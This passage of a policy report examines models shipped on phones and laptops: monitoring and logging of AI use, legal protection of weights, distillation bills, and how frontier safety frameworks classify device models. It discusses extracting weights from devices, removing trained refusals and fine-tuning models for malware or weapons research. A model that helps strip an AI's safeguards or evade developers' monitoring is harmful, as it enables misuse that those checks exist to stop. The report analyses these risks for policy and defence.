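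Events supported the warning about attackers. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted NeuralHash from a version of iOS already on people's phones, and others soon produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year, Apple's head of privacy argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

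Scanning conversations with an AI model would be harder, because no list of known dangerous prompts could cover everything people might write, so the device would need a classifier. At the false-alarm rate assumed above, a person who makes 7,300 requests a year would trigger about seven false alarms, well below a threshold of 30. But false alarms are concentrated among people who write about dangerous subjects, and a virologist or a crime novelist could pass 30 in a week. The threshold would also miss someone who needs only one dangerous answer. People with serious plans could run an extracted copy of the model without the scanner, so it would mainly monitor people who had no reason to remove it.

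### How the balance shifts with a model's abilities

Monitoring a phone's summariser would prevent very little harm. Criminals can use such a model. In one scam that OpenAI describes, fraudsters posing as lawyers used ChatGPT mostly for translation, which a small model can often do well enough. But if the developer blocked them, they could switch to a free model the same day. The developer would also be collecting the emails and messages of millions of people, a large loss of privacy for so little protection.

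Monitoring can prevent much more when a model is strong enough to carry out a long attack or guide difficult research, because good substitutes are fewer and harder to run. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the older, weaker models gave only limited help. Those classifiers worked without anyone reading logs, so a confidential server could have run them too.

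Logs matter most when the danger depends on who is asking. Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, work that could lead to either painkillers or weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't permit the good uses of such work while blocking the bad ones, and that a developer also needs to retain data and verify its users. The Frontier Model Forum expects logs to become more important as models act with less supervision, because developers will face failures that their automatic checks were not built to recognise.

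A general-purpose agent with dangerous abilities therefore belongs on a server where investigators can examine its recent use, even though this exposes users to the risks that OpenAI's customers faced. The developer can reduce those risks by keeping logs briefly and restricting who may read them. For customers with especially sensitive data, such as hospitals, it could verify the institution and then offer the same model without detailed monitoring. This relies on the customer to keep its access secure. One criminal group used a key stolen from a company to attack other organisations for about three weeks, and all of the activity appeared under the company's name.

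## What the law adds once weights can be copied

A developer whose weights have been copied can't recall the copies or see how people use them, but it can still sue. No US or EU statute settles who owns weights, so the developer has to rely on laws written for books, software and trade secrets.

| Protection | What the developer must show | Whom it binds | How shipping affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
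| Copyright | A person authored the weights | Everyone | No effect on ownership, but the developer may become a distributor of works the model memorised |
| Trade secret | The weights are valuable because they are secret, and the developer took reasonable measures to keep them so | People who got them improperly, or knew that someone else had | Buyers may lawfully take the product apart |
| Contract | The person accepted the terms | Only people who accepted | Copies reach strangers who accepted nothing |
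| Anti-circumvention | Someone broke a lock on a copyrighted work, or supplied a tool for it | Lock-breakers and toolmakers | Attackers get the lock along with the file |

### Whether weights have an author

Copyright would be the most useful protection because it binds even a stranger who finds the file online, but in the United States it requires a human author. The Copyright Office announced in 2023 that it would not register work that a machine produces without creative input from a person. It compared prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry them out. According to Penn Libraries, a federal appeals court ruled against the inventor Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture he credited to his "Creativity Machine". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings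 and Settlements*).

Those decisions concern pictures and text, but Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights probably have no stronger claim to copyright. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. Weights are also functional, and US copyright excludes any procedure, process or method of operation, whatever form it takes. *Shadow Derivatives*, a *Texas Law Review* article, treats that exclusion as a deliberate policy choice rather than a gap for courts to fill.

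The best argument that copyright covers model weights compares them to compiled software. In 1983 Apple won a ruling that copyright covers a program stored as ones and zeros, which hardly anyone can read. Someone who copies a weights file copies all of it, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data. But gathering nearly everything on the web takes little creativity, and a right in the dataset would not obviously extend to the weights. The claim looks stronger for an adapter trained on a few hundred examples that a team wrote itself. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but someone who extracts the weights can run them with another program.

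The EU has a separate database right, which lasts 15 years and protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, considers whether it could cover weights. A database must consist of independent items arranged systematically. Anyone can look up a single weight in a file, but the number means nothing to a human reader. However, Sousa e Silva notes that the EU's top court has read the definition broadly enough to include a topographical map.

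Two further obstacles to claiming the EU database right may matter more. The EU Court of Justice does not count money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting it, and training arguably creates the weights. The right is also reserved for makers based in the EU, so a US company might not be able to claim it.

### When weights contain other people's work

Courts have said more about a different question, whether weights contain copies of the works a model learned from. That question concerns what a developer owes to writers and photographers, and courts in London and Munich answered it differently within a week of each other.

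The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that bringing the model's weights into the UK amounted to importing an infringing copy of its photographs (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025). She found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025), but concluded that the point would benefit from the Court of Appeal's consideration (CMS, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

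GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, brought the Munich case and showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce song lyrics without any deceptive prompting. On 11 November 2025 the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that the details of how memorisation works did not matter (translated in Taylor Wessing (2025)). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, writes that an exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself. Preiss and Hersey (2025) reported that December, in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, that OpenAI had decided to appeal.

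The two rulings, which The Decoder presents as opposites, differ partly because the evidence differed. The London judge found no stored photographs, while the Munich judges had seen the model output the lyrics. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that weights can infringe if the model has memorised a substantial part of a protected work, which fits both results.

This question matters more to a developer that ships its model. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability's weights entered the UK only with the downloadable version, because the web version ran on servers abroad. If Getty wins its appeal, a developer might avoid liability by keeping the model on a foreign server, but not if it puts the same weights on British phones. Under the Munich ruling, every phone would hold a copy of any lyrics the model had memorised, and an output filter would not remove them. Testing for memorised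 text before launch therefore protects the developer as well as the people whose data it used.

The model's answers can create legal risk wherever it runs. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's top court suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

A developer could train its model to memorise text that it owns, then claim copyright in that part of the weights file. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) describes weights as a compressed form of the training data, which would probably make them a derivative work. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would argue this in court, because the argument would support the writers and artists who are suing AI developers on the same theory.

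### Trade secrets

Trade secret law does not require an author. Under the US statute, a developer must have taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The weights must also be valuable because other people don't know them and can't readily discover them by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets a similar test.

A well-guarded server-side model should pass the law's test for protective measures. A model like the early Gemini Nano, which Chrome stored in an ordinary folder, probably would not. Encrypting the file helps even if somebody eventually breaks the encryption, since the measures only have to be reasonable.

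Reverse engineering is the largest gap in trade secret protection, and encryption does not close it. The US statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" that make taking a secret unlawful. The EU directive lets people study, disassemble and test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Someone who buys a phone and extracts its weights may therefore not have broken trade secret law. An employee who leaks the same file, or an intruder who takes it from a server, does not have this defence.

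Publication can end trade secret protection. After DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, spread across the internet, the film industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner, one of the many people who had posted it, for revealing a trade secret. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against Bunner because the industry had not shown that the information was still secret when he posted it. A developer whose weights appear online therefore has to act within days, while it can still argue that few people have them.

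China has gone further in protecting weights, but through its Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, trained a model that turns users' photographs into cartoon characters. Yiruike later added a similar effect to its camera app, B612. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers nearly identical, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

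In March 2025 the court ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law, but not under copyright law, even though artists had drawn the training images by hand. China's top court has since included a case on model weights among its typical cases, which guide other judges, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. The ruling applies to a rival that copies a model to sell a competing product, but it would be much harder to use against someone who isn't competing with the developer.

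### What a contract can forbid

A developer's terms can ban reverse engineering, copying and harmful uses. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contracts the last real line of defence for weights. Contracts matter partly because a valid ban on reverse engineering could remove the protection that EU trade secret law otherwise gives a buyer who reverse engineers a product. US courts disagree about whether to enforce such bans.

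A contract's main weakness is that it binds only the people who agreed to it. For example, an app developer who delivers models through Google's app store has to follow Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, which reserves each downloaded model for that developer's own apps. If a user copies the file out and posts it, the next person to download it hasn't agreed to any terms. The developer could sue the user who posted it, if it can identify them, but would struggle to prove how much money it lost.

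US developers face another obstacle, preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name. Courts apply this rule differently. An influential 1996 decision held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so courts can enforce it. But in 2022 an appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, after Google displayed its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court would not let it use its terms of service to control copying.

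A developer without copyright in its weights is in a similar position to Genius. Henderson and Lemley think terms against harmful uses have a better chance than terms against copying or competing, because a ban on impersonating people, for instance, has little to do with copyright. As of 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms.

EU law is more favorable to these contracts in one respect. In 2015, in a case about Ryanair's flight data, the EU's top court held that the Database Directive's limits on contracts do not apply to a database that the directive doesn't protect. The owner of an unprotected database can therefore restrict its customers more freely than the owner of a protected one, but those restrictions don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to the contract.

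Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that many of these terms should be unenforceable because they discourage good-faith research and limit competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

### Breaking a digital lock

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools made for that purpose. It might apply to a buyer who would not be liable under trade secret law, because breaking the lock is itself the offence.

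Anti-circumvention law applies only when there is a technical protection measure to circumvent. Users who copied weights.bin from Chrome's folder did not have to bypass one. Removing a model's trained refusals is also unlikely to count as circumvention. Henderson and Lemley doubt that refusals qualify as a technical protection measure, partly because they are so brittle.

The lock must also protect a copyrighted work, so if weights have no author, a developer that encrypts only its weights may have no claim. The developer's best reply is that the same encryption also protects its software, which is copyrighted. Courts have disagreed about how far that argument goes. In 2004 one appeals court rejected a garage-door-opener maker's section 1201 claim over a rival's remote control, because customers who used the remote infringed no copyright. In 2010 another held that breaking an access lock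 can be unlawful even without infringement.

The EU's counterpart, in a 2001 directive, covers locks that protect copyright, related rights or the database right. A developer that held a database right in its weights could therefore rely on the directive even without copyright in them. If it held neither right, it would face much the same problem as in the United States.

Researchers have some protection under section 1201, which contains exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also add temporary exemptions, and in October 2024 renewed one for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. The Librarian refused a separate exemption for research into bias and other flaws in generative AI, after the Copyright Office advised that the main obstacles to that work were account bans and terms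 of service rather than section 1201. The security exemption lets a researcher break a digital lock, but not publish the weights or distribute a tool for extracting them.

### Takedown notices

A takedown notice is the quickest remedy and needs no judge. Under US law, a website that removes a file promptly after a copyright complaint avoids liability for hosting it. The person who posted the file can object, and the site must then restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A company that knowingly makes a false copyright claim can owe damages, which is a reason for caution because nobody knows whether copyright protects weights.

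Meta had offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they leaked. In March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. No court decided whether Meta owned the weights.

The French company Mistral responded differently in January 2024, when someone posted a compressed copy of one of its models on Hugging Face under the name miqu. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked the model, and he publicly suggested that the poster might credit Mistral.

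The EU's Digital Services Act lets people report any illegal content to a hosting site, not just copyright infringement, so a developer could report a file of its model's weights as a stolen trade secret. The developer would have to explain why the file is illegal, which is difficult if the person who posted it took the weights from their own phone.

### Distillation and the 2026 bills

A developer has an even weaker claim against someone who distils its model, because it probably has no copyright in the model's answers and usually assigns any rights in them to the user. That leaves the contract, which usually forbids customers to train competing models. Henderson and Lemley compare a claim under that term to the Genius case, and add that developers who trained on other people's websites would make unsympathetic plaintiffs. A developer that sued to enforce its terms might also strengthen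 the cases against it.

The US government has treated distillation mainly as a matter of national security. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill would require the government to assess what it calls model extraction attacks and list the foreign entities responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A House committee approved it 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The next day the White House issued a memorandum on the same problem.

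In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Senators introduced their own bill in August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*). In October, members of both parties proposed federal guidance for companies on resisting distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The House bill had still not passed in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it.

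The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the House bill but objects that it defines extraction too broadly and relies heavily on violations of terms of service. For device models, that definition could also be too narrow, because someone who distils from an extracted copy needs no account and may never have accepted any terms. The bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source American models. That could cover a foreign adversary taking weights from a phone, but it would not cover an American hobbyist who did the same.

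### One leak, three people

Suppose a company ships an encrypted model on its phones, and each phone's licence forbids reverse engineering. A buyer works out how to decrypt the weights, and the company considers what it could do about three people.

The first is a hobbyist who posts the file under their own name. The company can sue for breach of the licence, but a court might refuse to enforce it, and the hobbyist has little money. Trade secret law may permit what the hobbyist did. If section 1201 applies, the company can claim its actual losses or between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to people who broke the lock wilfully and for commercial or financial gain. A lawyer's letter would probably persuade the hobbyist to delete the post, but by then other people may have the file.

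The threat of such a letter does deter some people, but often the wrong ones. Careful researchers have reputations and jobs to protect, and they are also the people most likely to report a flaw.

A competitor that ships the model in its own app has far more to lose. The company can buy the app and compare the weights, which usually remain recognisably similar after fine-tuning. It knows whom to sue and can ask a court to stop sales or an app store to remove the product. If the competitor downloaded a file it knew an employee had leaked, the trade secret claim is strong. If the file came from lawful reverse engineering, the competitor might win in the United States, but only after an expensive case that could scare away its customers and investors.

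The competitor can weigh this in advance. Suppose that using the stolen model would save it $5 million, that it has a 50% chance of losing in court, and that losing would cost $20 million:

expected loss: 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million

The legal risk makes copying the weights a poor choice for a competitor, especially when it can build on a free open-weight model without that risk. The law deters this kind of copying best. It would do less to deter a competitor from distilling the model and shipping new weights, because comparing the files would show no match.

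An anonymous criminal who fine-tunes the weights to write malware can ignore nearly all of these laws. The criminal works offline and never publishes the altered model, so the company has no copy to compare with its own and nobody to sue. If the chance of a judgment is 1%, the same $20 million penalty has an expected cost of $200,000, and a criminal with no assets within the court's reach would not pay even that. A claim over a phone's licence is unlikely to deter someone who already risks prison for computer crime. A developer estimating the harm an extracted model could do should assume that these laws will not restrain this person.

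## How safety frameworks and regulations treat a model shipped on devices

Copyright and trade secret law apply mainly to people who copy a model, while AI safety rules put duties on its developer. Some are statutes, and others are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes its own rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards or security. Most were written for developers who either keep the weights on their own servers or publish them for anyone to download. A model shipped on phones under a closed licence fits neither case, because the developer hasn't published the weights but extraction can in effect release them.

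Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* never mention models stored on users' devices. Neither does California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, or Commitment 6 on protecting weights, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice. Developers therefore have to apply definitions written for other cases. The table gives the most natural reading of each definition for a closed-licence model whose weights the device's owner could extract.

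| Document | Does the shipped model count as secured? | Does it count as released? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not at the levels recommended for dangerous models | Externally deployed, but not openly released |
| Meta | Unclear | Yes, as a "closed release" |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear, because "unreleased" has no definition |
| EU Code, Commitment 6 | No | Only if its weights are "publicly available for download" |
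| California's SB 53 | Unclear | Deployed, but "unreleased" has no definition |

### RAND's five security levels

Google takes its security scale from a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. They defined each of the five levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
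| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The scale assumes that attackers start without access to the weights and have to reach them without being caught. The owner of a phone already has the weights and the hardware that decrypts them. No security team is watching, and the owner loses nothing from a failed attempt except perhaps the phone.

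Gemini Nano in Chrome did not meet even level 1, because users could copy it from an ordinary folder. An encrypted model on a well-designed phone might meet level 1 and perhaps level 2. Level 3 is much harder, because ten experts with $1 million could buy hundreds of phones and destroy some of them to study the chips. Physical access also makes attacks cheaper, as TEE.fail showed on protected servers. Attackers at levels 4 and 5 have more people, more time and better laboratories.

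Breaking into the newest iPhone might still cost more than the level 3 budget. But the weights' security level depends on the least secure device that carries them. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model also runs on Macs, which give their owners much more control than iPhones do.

### Google's thresholds and its exception for open release

Google's framework, version 3.1 from April 2026, is built around Critical Capability Levels. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm if a model had no safeguards. Google recommends a minimum security level for each:

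| Ability | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Helping people with few or moderate resources to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ |
| Helping with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (exploratory) | 2+ |
| Substantially speeding up AI development | 3 |
| Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 |

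Level 2+ is Google's addition to the scale. It adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Its measures include background checks, isolated processing of untrusted files and a 24-hour response team, none of which protects a file on a customer's phone.

Releasing a model on phones is an external deployment, which Google defines as "model releases to entities outside of Google". But Google's safety framework covers frontier models, whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Gemini Nano is far weaker than the largest Gemini models, so it falls outside that definition. Google says only that it may check non-frontier models to see whether they need a full assessment.

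If a device model did reach one of the misuse thresholds, Google could meet its own security condition in any of three ways:

- apply the recommended security level;
- decide that some other level is adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models;
- decide that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Shipping the weights would rule out the recommended level in practice. The exception for open release also suits such a model poorly, because a closed device model gives researchers and other developers few of the benefits of an open one. Google would then have to judge that some other level is adequate, and the framework sets few limits on that judgement. Google would also have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, even though it couldn't monitor use or suspend accounts.

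Google's reason for choosing level 2+ for weapons shows why devices need separate treatment. The people who would gain most from such a model have few or moderate resources, so Google considers them unlikely to be able to steal it. That makes sense for a model in a data centre, but if the model is on phones, they can wait for a more skilled person to extract the weights and post them.

### Meta's closed and open releases

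Meta's framework comes closest to classifying models shipped on devices. Version 2, also from April 2026, defines a closed release as a model "released widely in Meta products" but not "directly available to external partners with open weights". An open release means publishing weights "for open research and/or development". A closed-licence model inside a Meta app or smart glasses would therefore be a closed release, even though its weights would be on every device.

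The label affects how Meta tests the model. For a closed deployment, Meta considers attackers who can only send requests through an interface. For an open one, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. To estimate the most these attackers could achieve, Meta itself trains the model on dangerous subjects.

This difference could change a release decision. In its first round of cybersecurity tests, Meta gives a model ten tries at each simple hacking challenge. It rates the model "moderate or lower" if the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category. Suppose a model for smart glasses solves 65% in its best category as shipped and 80% after fine-tuning. It would pass as a closed release, but if the release were open, Meta would provisionally rate it "high" and hold it back until harder tests were complete.

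The bar is lower than it sounds. If a model has the same chance p of solving each challenge on every try, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. A little fine-tuning could therefore be enough to move a model across the line.

Meta can still avoid the mistake under its present rules. It says that its imagined attackers should reflect "the specific deployment context", and it offers the two cases only as examples. A tester would therefore fine-tune a device model if they considered how it is deployed, but not if they only looked up "closed release" in the glossary.

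Meta also promises to update its published risk report when circumstances materially change its assessment, such as a move from closed deployment to open release. If someone outside Meta extracted a model's weights and posted them, this promise should still require an update, even though Meta had not openly released the weights itself.

### What OpenAI and other developers cover

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law and the EU Code. The framework lists encryption, monitoring and approval by several people among the protections for "unreleased model weights", but doesn't define "unreleased". Software companies usually call a product released once they ship it. By that definition, a model shipped on phones would lose these protections at launch. If "released" instead means published for download, the model would still need them, but it would be impractical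 for several OpenAI employees to approve each use of a customer's phone.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework (the April 2025 version) addresses the problem more directly. It calls for reassessing a model when a major change in deployment, such as releasing its weights, makes earlier reports unreliable. It also covers distilled models whose abilities rise unexpectedly. Putting an existing model on phones would reasonably count as a major change in deployment, although OpenAI doesn't give it as an example.

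Anthropic has offered its Claude models from servers, so it has had no device model to classify under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The security standard it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 aimed to stop most criminal groups, but not the most capable states, from stealing the weights. If a model needed that standard, a copy on a phone would be very unlikely to meet it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to rely more on published risk reports.

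Microsoft ships small language models with some Windows computers. Its February 2025 framework calls for protecting high-risk models against most criminal groups and insiders. That same month, Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeds its critical thresholds without adequate safeguards, including protection for the weights. Both companies wrote these rules for their most capable models, so a small model on a laptop would normally fall outside them.

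### Whether a hidden browser download ends the EU's security duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models. Companies can show that they comply with those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and Apple was not on the first published list of signatories.

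In Commitment 6, signatories promise to adequately protect models against theft and unauthorised release. They don't have to protect a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. The duty also ends once a model's own parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

Gemini Nano in Chrome is a useful test of this wording, although the model is probably too small for the duty to apply. Chrome downloads the model file for free to any eligible computer, where users can find and copy it. On a literal reading, the parameters are therefore publicly available for download, since Commitment 6 doesn't require a licence, an announcement or documentation for them to count as such.

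There is a reasonable case against that reading. Google offered people a browser feature, and the file came with it. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Code describes holding back a public download at first as one way to introduce a model gradually, which suggests that its drafters had deliberate publication in mind. The Code also states that the whole text should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

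That aim supports the literal reading for Chrome, since guarding a server copy achieves little when the same file is in an ordinary folder on millions of computers. The Chrome file therefore probably meets the wording. An encrypted model on a locked phone probably doesn't, because most people can't get at its parameters.

This leads to a strange result for a model that the Code does cover. If its parameters are not public, the developer has to follow the detailed measures in the chapter's appendix or achieve the same objectives in another way. These include:

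- keeping a registry of every device that stores the parameters;
- preventing unauthorised copying to devices it does not manage;
- encrypting the parameters and decrypting them only in temporary memory;
- restricting physical access to the machines that hold them.

A phone maker could encrypt the model, but it can't restrict owners' physical access to their own phones. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to use weaker protection, because encrypting a shipped model could put them in breach of the Code, while leaving the same model in an open folder could let them argue that their duty has ended.

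The literal reading has two other awkward effects. If Chrome's file counts as public, any weaker model from another signatory also becomes exempt from Commitment 6. And the wording doesn't specify who makes the parameters available, so a thief who posts them online could end the developer's duty to protect them.

The chapter's rules on safety testing suit device models better. Signatories have to choose safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The chapter also lists guardrail removal and model theft among the sources of risk to consider. A signatory that followed these rules would test a device model much as it would test an open one, regardless of how Commitment 6 is interpreted.

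Signatories can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, provided the new model raises no materially different scenario for harm. A phone model will usually score below the server model it came from, so signatories have a reason to use this exemption. But extracting the weights from a phone is a materially different scenario if the earlier assessment assumed that they would stay on a server.

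### How the EU counts the computing power behind a distilled model

The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) gives an estimate for ordinary dense language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A phone model with 3 billion parameters, trained on an assumed 15 trillion tokens, would take:

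6 × 3 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^23

This amount of training compute is above 10^23 floating-point operations, the level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. The developer would therefore have to provide documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. But the compute is 1/37 of the 10^25 operations at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. To reach that threshold, the developer would have to train the model on about 556 trillion tokens.

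Many phone models learn from a larger model, and the Commission's rules for counting the larger model's computation depend on how the phone model learns from it. In the table, the server model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token.

| How the developer makes the phone model | What it adds to the phone model's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it on 15 trillion tokens of public text | Nothing | 2.7 × 10^23 |
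| Has the server model privately write 1 trillion of those tokens | The operations used to write them, about 2 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^23 |
| Cuts down the server model's weights and trains what is left | All of the server model's training | More than 5 × 10^25 |

The Commission expressly leaves out the computation used to train a parent model from which a new model is distilled. It counts the computation used to generate private training text, including text the developer discards, and the computation used to train any existing weights built into the new model. Two AI models for phones with the same size and ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

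The Commission doesn't list the case in which the student learns from the server model's probabilities for existing text. Running the server model over all 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token. A server model that used a trillion parameters per token would need 3 × 10^25, enough to cross the threshold. The Commission's general rule is to count whatever contributed to a model's abilities, so this computation probably counts, but a developer could dispute it.

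Some legal advice treats distilled and quantized models alike. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that both inherit the original model's computing power. This is right for a quantized copy, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. But for a distilled model that starts from new weights, the advice conflicts with the Commission's exclusion of the parent's training.

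Apple's models show why outsiders may be unable to apply the rule. Its phone and server models share a foundation, and the computing power used to train that foundation counts toward the phone models' total only if the two share weights. Apple hasn't said whether they do, or how much computing power that training took.

The European Commission considers a model built into an app to be on the market once the app appears in a European app store. For models with systemic risk, it also expects developers to report serious security breaches, including the exfiltration of parameters. It doesn't explain whether this covers a buyer who takes the weights from their own phone. The Commission can order a recall, which would remove the product from sale but not bring back extracted copies.

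The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's top court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The threshold may also rise. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Our 3-billion-parameter model would need more than 5,000 trillion training tokens to be covered.

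California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Shipping a model on phones is deployment because customers use it, so the developer of a covered model would have to publish a report on the model before shipping it. Large developers must also describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase that OpenAI repeats. The law doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether those practices should continue after the model ships.

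The law treats unauthorised access to a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone extracted the weights from a phone, the developer would therefore not have to report it until the extraction had led to death or injury, which would be too late for the state to prepare.

New York's legislature chose broader wording in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Under the bill, making a model "foreseeably available" to others for use, modification or copying counted as deploying it. A developer that expects people to extract the weights could hardly deny that copying is foreseeable. The bill also counted theft or "inadvertent release" of weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

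The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Most phone models would have fallen below that threshold. The example above would cost about $750,000, assuming each processor performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $4 an hour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The June wording is therefore more useful as a source of ideas than as a legal guide to the final act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

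### Whether the gap matters

Defenders of the present rules can point out that the missing category doesn't affect today's phone models. These models typically fall below the EU's and California's computing thresholds for the most advanced models, and they are much less capable than models anyone can download. Google clears a model that reaches none of its capability levels, and Meta considers a model rated "moderate or lower" safe for broad deployment without special measures, so neither company needs to decide whether such a model counts as secured or released. New rules would add paperwork for small developers and might push them to keep useful features on servers instead of running them privately on devices.

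The best argument for acting early is that device models are becoming more capable, but the thresholds measure training compute rather than ability. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then in a little over three years a model trained with 2.7 × 10^23 operations could match a current model trained with 10^25, while staying below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Small models may hit other limits before then, particularly in how many facts they can store. But Apple's use of flash storage has already raised the practical size of a phone model from a few billion parameters to 20 billion.

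Another rough estimate has phone models reaching the level OpenAI treats as "High" in biology earlier, around June 2027. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in July 2025, and the estimate assumes that phone models trail the frontier by 23 months. That lag comes from a single coding benchmark, so the date is not a reliable forecast, but it is a reason to test phone models' biology capabilities.

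Even then, extracting a phone model's weights would usually add little risk if open-weight models stayed much more capable than phone models. That could change if open-weight developers removed more of the dangerous knowledge from their models, or if governments restricted new open-weight releases.

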